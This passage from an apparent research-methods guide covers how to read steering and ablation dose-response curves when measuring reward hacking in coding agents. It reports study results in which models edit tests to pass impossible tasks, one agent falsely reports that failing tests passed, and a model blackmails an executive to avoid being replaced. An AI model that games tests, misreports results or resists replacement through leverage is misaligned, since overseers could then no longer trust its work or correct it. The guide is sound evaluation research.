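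Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original and found that none used a margin stated in advance. In an ablation study, the experimenter should state separate margins for competence and hacking before the main runs. In the 200-task example, the unpaired 90% interval for the difference in hacking between the ablated model and the control is 1.1 to 13.9 points. With a margin of 5 points, the experimenter can't claim that the disposition stayed the same, and the 95% interval doesn't establish that it changed.

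## Reading dose-response curves

A matched control tests only one dose, so the result can depend on which dose the experimenter picked. A weak intervention may not change the hack rate, and a strong one may break the model. Running the same tasks at many doses shows whether the model's behavior or its coding skill changes first.

### Sweeping the dose in both directions

With steering, the experimenter varies the coefficient α across negative values, zero and positive values. With partial ablation, the experimenter raises λ from 0 to 1 to remove the coding component, or sets it below zero to amplify that component.

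The same coefficient can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another, because activations differ in typical length between layers. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) therefore gives steering strengths relative to the average activation length at that layer. A strength of 0.5 then adds a vector half that length.

Four measurements belong on the same plot:

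- the hack rate, on ordinary tasks, impossible twins and easy problems with a planted shortcut
- the honest solve rate, on the original problems
- effort, such as the number of honest attempts before the model hacks or stops
- failure recognition, the share of failed test runs after which the model correctly reports that the tests failed

In the following invented sweeps, an experimenter gradually removes the coding direction from three models and runs them on ordinary tasks:

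| Fraction removed (λ) | Model A hacks | Model A solves | Model B hacks | Model B solves | Model C hacks | Model C solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 80% | 6% | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 80% | 9% | 70% | 6% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80% | 12% | 60% | 7% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 80% | 18% | 40% | 24% | 20% |

Models A and B have identical hack rates at every dose, but for different reasons. Model A solves as many tasks as before, while the share of unsolved tasks that it hacks rises from 30% to 90%. Lost programming skill can't explain that rise, so the curve supports a change in disposition. The other two measurements could still change this reading. If Model A makes fewer honest attempts before it hacks, that is part of the changed disposition. If it can no longer interpret test results, it has lost a skill that the solve rate doesn't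 measure.

Model B always hacks 30% of the tasks it doesn't solve, so lost skill explains the whole increase in hacking. If that share had also risen, skill and disposition might both have changed, and the experimenter would need a matched control at each dose to separate them.

Model C's hack rate hardly moves until its coding skill collapses. In the last two rows the model is damaged, and it again hacks about 30% of the tasks it doesn't solve. The informative rows are the first three, where removing up to half of the direction had almost no effect on hacking. This is some evidence against a coding disposition, although a behavior with a threshold might change only at a larger dose.

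If a direction controls hacking, its curve should look like Model A's at low doses, even if it looks like Model B's at high doses. At low doses, the effect on behavior grows in proportion to the dose, while the damage grows with the square of the dose, so behavior should change first.

Real curves can have more complicated shapes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a dose at which behavior flips, a "sweet spot", and a dose at which the output collapses. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three shapes among five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly broke down. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed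 the agent's most common action, asking the user a question, and no other action took its place. An experimenter who measured persistence by how rarely the agent stopped to ask would have mistaken this suppression for an improvement.

### A direction for tasks going badly

*Breaking Bad* contains a detailed sweep of this kind, though not for a coding direction. Its direction, which the researchers call task badness, represents a task going badly. They had three models write short stories about 50 jobs, such as tuning a piano or merging a software branch, with the work going well in some stories and badly in others. The instructions banned emotional language and any summary of how the work was going, and none of the stories involved hacking. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories, after the researchers removed the main components of variation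 in neutral dialogues.

To check what the direction represents, they gave the models output from failing tests, along with a sentence saying how many tests had failed and how many seconds the run took. The component along the direction rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

The main sweep steered Qwen3.6-27B on one impossible twin from ImpossibleBench, a task whose tests contradict each other. Doses are fractions of the activation's length at layer 51, and negative doses subtract the direction. The right-hand column covers only runs without a hack and gives the share of replies to a rejected submission that pointed out the contradiction.

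| Dose | Hack rate | Replies that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Down to −0.25, the curve resembles Model A's. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most two points, and the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy. But it became more persistent. Runs without a hack kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit, and runs that hacked first edited a test at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering.

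Some of the honest runs might have hacked later if the limit had been higher, so the 39% hack rate depends on that limit. But a short delay is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the model has the same chance of hacking after each of ten failed submissions, a hack rate of 97% implies a chance of about 30% per failure, and a rate of 39% implies about 5%.

At −0.5 the hack rate is zero for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the agent repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after output showing that they had failed. An agent that reads a failure as a success never reaches the point where it used to cheat. It has lost a skill that programming requires, but this would look like perfect honesty if we measured only the hack rate.

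The obvious control, a solvable version of the task, did not reveal the problem. At the same dose, the model solved it in 20 of 20 runs. The researchers point out that this control can't detect the failure, because a model that reports success on a solvable task is usually right. Twenty successes are also compatible with a true solve rate as low as 83%. The benchmarks showed some damage, but nothing that would lead anyone to expect an agent that can't read a test report. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while scores on following instructions and declining unanswerable questions stayed stable.

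The first 58 points of the drop in hacking are therefore much better evidence about disposition than the last 39. An experimenter who ablates a coding direction and finds less hacking has to rule out capability loss. A better control is a solvable problem on which the model's first attempt usually fails, so it usually has to notice the failure and fix the program to succeed.

A hack rate of 97% can hardly rise, so the researchers tested the opposite sign on a twin task with an unsteered rate of 41%. Adding the direction raised that rate to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. The model identified the contradiction as often as before but stopped attempting honest fixes sooner. At +0.375, between 4% and 13% of requests ran past the time limit, and at +0.5 about 20% did. Damage therefore appears at both ends of the sweep but in different forms, so a single measure of competence could miss it.

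Even the moderate doses are large compared with the changes in an unsteered run. In the ten turns before a hack, the component along the direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, roughly a tenth of the change that a dose of 0.25 makes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) likewise found that its calibrated steering vectors were much larger than the models' natural activation changes. So a curve can show that a direction can change hacking, but not how much of the model's ordinary hacking the direction causes.

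### Other directions at the same dose

To find out whether the effect was specific to task badness, the researchers subtracted other directions from Qwen at −0.25 on the same twin:

| Direction subtracted | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About the same as with no steering |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

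The random direction rules out the simplest explanation, that any push of this length reduces hacking. Nostalgia, a stricter comparison, has no obvious connection with failing tests, but subtracting it still lowered the hacking rate by 14 points. So perhaps a quarter of the 58-point effect doesn't depend on anything about the task. The vectors are also matched by length rather than by KL divergence, so part of the ranking may reflect how strongly each one disturbs the model.

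The researchers then split the task badness direction into a part that 53 emotion directions can reproduce and a remainder. When both were rescaled to the same length, the emotional part lowered hacking to 33%, while the remainder lowered it only to 70%. Most of the direction's effect therefore seems to come from a blend of negative emotions, even though it was built from stories without emotional language. A coding direction could be mislabeled in the same way if, for instance, it acted mainly through a component for formal writing.

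The desperation direction follows earlier work at Anthropic. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged its activations and subtracted the mean across emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of that research, describes steering the model on programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. One task asked for a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Adding the "desperate" direction increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it.

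Reading the transcripts wouldn't have been a reliable substitute for measuring the hack rate. Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" raised the rate by the same amount, but the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters in the first case, while its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical in the second.

Another experiment in the same work shows that a falling curve can reflect a switch from one harmful behavior to another. An early version of the model played an email assistant that could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive over an affair. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail. At high doses, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which isn't blackmail but is also harmful. In a coding sweep, an agent might similarly stop editing tests because it has started deleting them, so the hack rate has to include every forbidden shortcut.

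### The part of an effect that reverses with sign

If a direction controls hacking, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects. General damage should move the hack rate the same way for both signs. Writing H(α) for the hack rate at dose α, we can split the change into two parts:

reversing part = [H(α) − H(−α)] / 2

non-reversing part = [H(α) + H(−α)] / 2 − H(0)

The two parts sum to the change caused by adding the direction. At small doses, the reversing part grows in proportion to α and the non-reversing part in proportion to α².

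*Breaking Bad* repeated its steering experiments on two more models, using a task-badness direction from each model's own stories. Gemma-4-31B worked on an impossible twin. GPT-OSS-20B worked on a solvable competition problem with a planted function that returns the answer, and was instructed not to rely on that function.

| Model and dose | Direction subtracted | Unsteered | Direction added | Reversing part | Non-reversing part |
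|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, 0.06 | 31% | 42% | 56% | 12.5 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0.05 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 16.5% | 2.7 points | −4.9 points |

Gemma's response almost entirely reverses when the steering direction is reversed. With about 50 runs per setting, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for the part that reverses and 17 for the part that doesn't, so the reversing part is probably real and the other is very uncertain. In GPT-OSS, hacking fell whichever way the researchers steered, and the larger part of the response doesn't reverse. If each steered setting had about 150 runs, as others in that experiment did, the margins are about 4 points for the reversing part and 7 for the other, and neither part is clearly different from zero.

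The researchers suggest a ceiling effect to explain why adding the direction didn't increase hacking in GPT-OSS. Runs that fail honestly already have as much task badness as runs that hack, which leaves it little room to rise. But steering raises the component along the direction however high it already is, so the explanation only works if increases above some level no longer affect hacking. An experimenter could test this by adding the direction early in a run, before failures accumulate.

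Another possible explanation is that adding the direction stopped some runs from getting far enough to cheat. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, GPT-OSS ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning on 49 of 541 prompts at −0.05, on 84 without steering and on 147 at +0.05. If the same shares of the programming runs had run out of tokens, the hack rates among the remaining runs would be about 12%, 22% and 23%. Adding the direction would then have had almost no effect on hacking, rather than slightly reducing it. These rates are only illustrative, because the share of unfinished runs on the programming problem may be quite different.

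The IFEval counts also show that an effect can reverse with the sign of the steering and still be a change in competence. Subtracting the direction helped the model finish its answers, and adding it did the opposite. In their comparison of steering methods, Yang and colleagues similarly found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to its target, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain.

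Adding and subtracting a coding direction could easily move the hack rate in opposite directions by changing only which tasks the model can solve, not its disposition to hack. Suppose a model never hacks tasks it can solve and hacks 30% of the others. Adding the direction raises the share it can solve from 80% to 90%, and subtracting it lowers the share to 70%. The hack rate is then 3% with the direction added, 6% without steering and 9% with it subtracted. The reversing part of the effect is −3 points and the non-reversing part is zero. A large reversing part is evidence against general damage, but the experimenter still needs the solve rate at both signs to distinguish a change in capability from a change in disposition.

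Less hacking can also come from a gain in skill unrelated to the direction's label. In the GPT-OSS experiment, subtracting task badness at −0.10 lowered hacking to 4.0%. One of the two random directions left it at 18.7%, but the other lowered it to 1 run in 146. This second direction also tripled output length and raised honest solves to 60%, apparently because the model reasoned much longer before it acted. Under the researchers' preregistered rule, the effect of task badness in GPT-OSS therefore does not count as specific to that direction.

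Effects that don't reverse can be just as hard to interpret. Raj had models write free-form answers and an AI judge rate how much the models made up, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether he steered towards hallucination or away from it, so none of the effect reversed. The same directions mostly worked as intended on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied the curvature of a behavioral score, which determines the α² term. In an experiment on jailbreaks, steering along the directions of sharpest curvature disrupted control of the behavior whichever sign they used.

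The size of this disruption varies between directions, so random controls estimate it only roughly. In the anti-sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues, the direction changed the score by +4.23 and its exact opposite changed it by −3.90, so the part of the effect that did not reverse was only 0.17. Random directions with the same KL had an average effect of 1.12. Reversing effects cancel in that average because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other. Subtracting 1.12 from the real effect would have greatly overcorrected for general disturbance.

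The split is also misleading when the unsteered hack rate is near 0% or 100%. On the twin with an unsteered hack rate of 97%, subtracting task badness at 0.25 gave 39%. Even if adding it had produced hacks in every run, the non-reversing part would still be −27.5 points, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Possible remedies are choosing tasks with a middling hack rate or repeating the split on log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. On that scale, the reversing and non-reversing parts are 0.52 and 0.04 for Gemma and 0.23 and −0.38 for GPT-OSS, the same pattern as before.

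### Counting only coherent output

At a high enough dose, a model produces text that is neither honest nor dishonest. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a range of doses that includes this point. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on identical programming prompts. The resulting direction represents what the fine-tuning changed rather than coding in general. They added it to the original model and gave the model 313 harmful requests.

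An answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful and an AI judge rated its coherence above 50 out of 100. As the steering strength rose from 1 to 2, 2.5, 3 and 5, the share of misaligned answers was 0.32%, 8.63%, 37.38%, 12.78% and 0%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that strong steering made the model safe again. Sorting the answers by coherence shows otherwise:

| Steering strength | Incoherent | Coherent and misaligned | Coherent and not misaligned | Mean coherence |
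|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 312 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 250 | 40 | 23 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 309 | 0 | 4 | 4.30 |

At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were misaligned, or 63%. The misaligned share of all answers fell because most answers had turned into repeated formatting markers and similar incoherent text. At strength 5, only four answers were coherent, and none of them were misaligned. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%, so the experiment can't show whether the model's disposition had changed back.

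Cao and colleagues also used the same method to make a direction from secure code. Steering with it at strength 3, in a different set of layers, produced no misaligned answers to the 313 requests. All 313 answers were coherent, so the zero count reflects the model's behavior rather than a loss of coherence.

A coding sweep needs a similar condition. A run might count as coherent if the model's tool calls are valid, its messages respond to the task and it submits a program that parses. The experimenter should fix this definition before the sweep. As with runs that contain no work, dividing the number of hacks by all runs can hide hacking, and dividing by only the coherent runs can bias the comparison. The experimenter should therefore report hacks, honest outcomes and incoherent runs separately at every dose, so that readers can calculate both rates.

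Measuring coherence doesn't replace measuring whether the model recognizes failing tests. When Qwen3.6-27B mistook failing tests for passing ones, its replies were fluent and referred to the actual test output, so a judge of coherence could easily accept them.

### Fixing the dose range in advance

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers tune steering strength ad hoc. If they choose the strength after seeing the hack rates, they can pick the one with the best-looking result. Testing eight doses, each at the 5% significance level, would give a 34% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent.

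The upper dose limit should come from a pilot on separate tasks that measures solve rate, failure recognition and coherence but not hacking. The highest usable dose is the last one before any of these falls by more than a margin chosen beforehand. By this rule, *Breaking Bad* would have stopped between −0.25 and −0.375, where recognition of the contradiction fell from 99% to 54%. The main sweep can include one or two doses beyond the limit to show where the model breaks down, but the estimate of its disposition should exclude them.

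A fitted dose-response curve can mislead when it includes doses at which the model's output has lost coherence. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models on refusal, in chat and in agent tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each dose sweep to find the dose with half the maximum effect. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, after its output had lost coherence. The fitted curve treated this collapse as part of the response and put the halfway dose about 20 units higher for the agent than for chat. When estimated from where the measured responses first crossed the halfway level, the agent's halfway dose was about 3.6 units lower than chat's. Pinto excluded the fitted result, which would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

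He requires a sweep to have at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the halfway point. He also caps the dose at the point where the direction's effect is no longer clearer than that of random directions of the same length. For a coding sweep, doses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 in each direction would satisfy the first two conditions, and the pilot would show whether they also lie on both sides of the halfway point. Each direction needs its own pilot, because some break a model at doses where others do not.

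The pilot also has to use the same kind of task as the main experiment. In Gemma-3-12B, steering reached half its maximum effect in agent tasks at 62% of the dose it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed a dose about 21% higher in agent tasks than in chat. If damage shifts as steering did in Gemma, a dose that is harmless on short chat problems could impair an agent. The experimenter would see hacking change in the agent runs while competence stayed flat in chat, and would mistake the impairment for a change in disposition.

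Finally, the plan should name either one primary dose or a trend test across all usable doses. A trend test uses more of the data. In the Gemma experiment from *Breaking Bad*, the decline from 42% to 31% and then to 20% at −0.12 was clearer as a trend than at any single dose.

### When full ablation gives only one dose

Full ablation removes the whole component, so the experimenter can't vary its strength, and there is no opposite sign to compare. The best remedy is to treat full ablation as the λ = 1 end of a partial-ablation curve and also test values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the model is still competent at 0.5 but not at 1, the evidence about its disposition comes from the result at 0.5.

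These intermediate doses can remove much more of the component than the chosen fraction. If the experimenter removes half of it at each of ten places in the model, and nothing in between restores it, only about 0.1% is left. Editing the weights avoids this compounding. If the experimenter subtracts λ v vᵀW instead of v vᵀW in the weight edit from the first section, and also scales the bias edit by λ, every contribution along v is multiplied by (1 − λ), and so is the total, apart from changes in what later layers compute.

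Negative values of λ move the component in the opposite direction from ablation. In the two-dimensional example, the average component along v is 7 on coding inputs and 2 on other inputs. Ablation towards the mean with λ = 0.5 lowers 7 to 4.5, and λ = −0.5 raises it to 9.5. At λ = 1 the component becomes 2, which is normal for non-code text, but at λ = −1 it becomes 12, which may be higher than the model ever produces without intervention. The sign-reversal split is therefore more trustworthy at λ = ±0.5 than at λ = ±1.

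A second check is the sufficiency test that Wang and colleagues describe, which here means adding the direction to prompts outside programming. If ablation removes coding habits but adding the direction to a request for a travel plan never produces them, the direction may be necessary but not sufficient, or the ablation may have damaged the model.

Sometimes full ablation is the only intervention available, for example when another group has released a model with the direction already removed from its weights. The experimenter can still compare the ablated model with a capability-matched control and test whether the ablated model detects failures. But if full ablation has removed much of the model's skill, the experimenter has no weaker dose to test instead.
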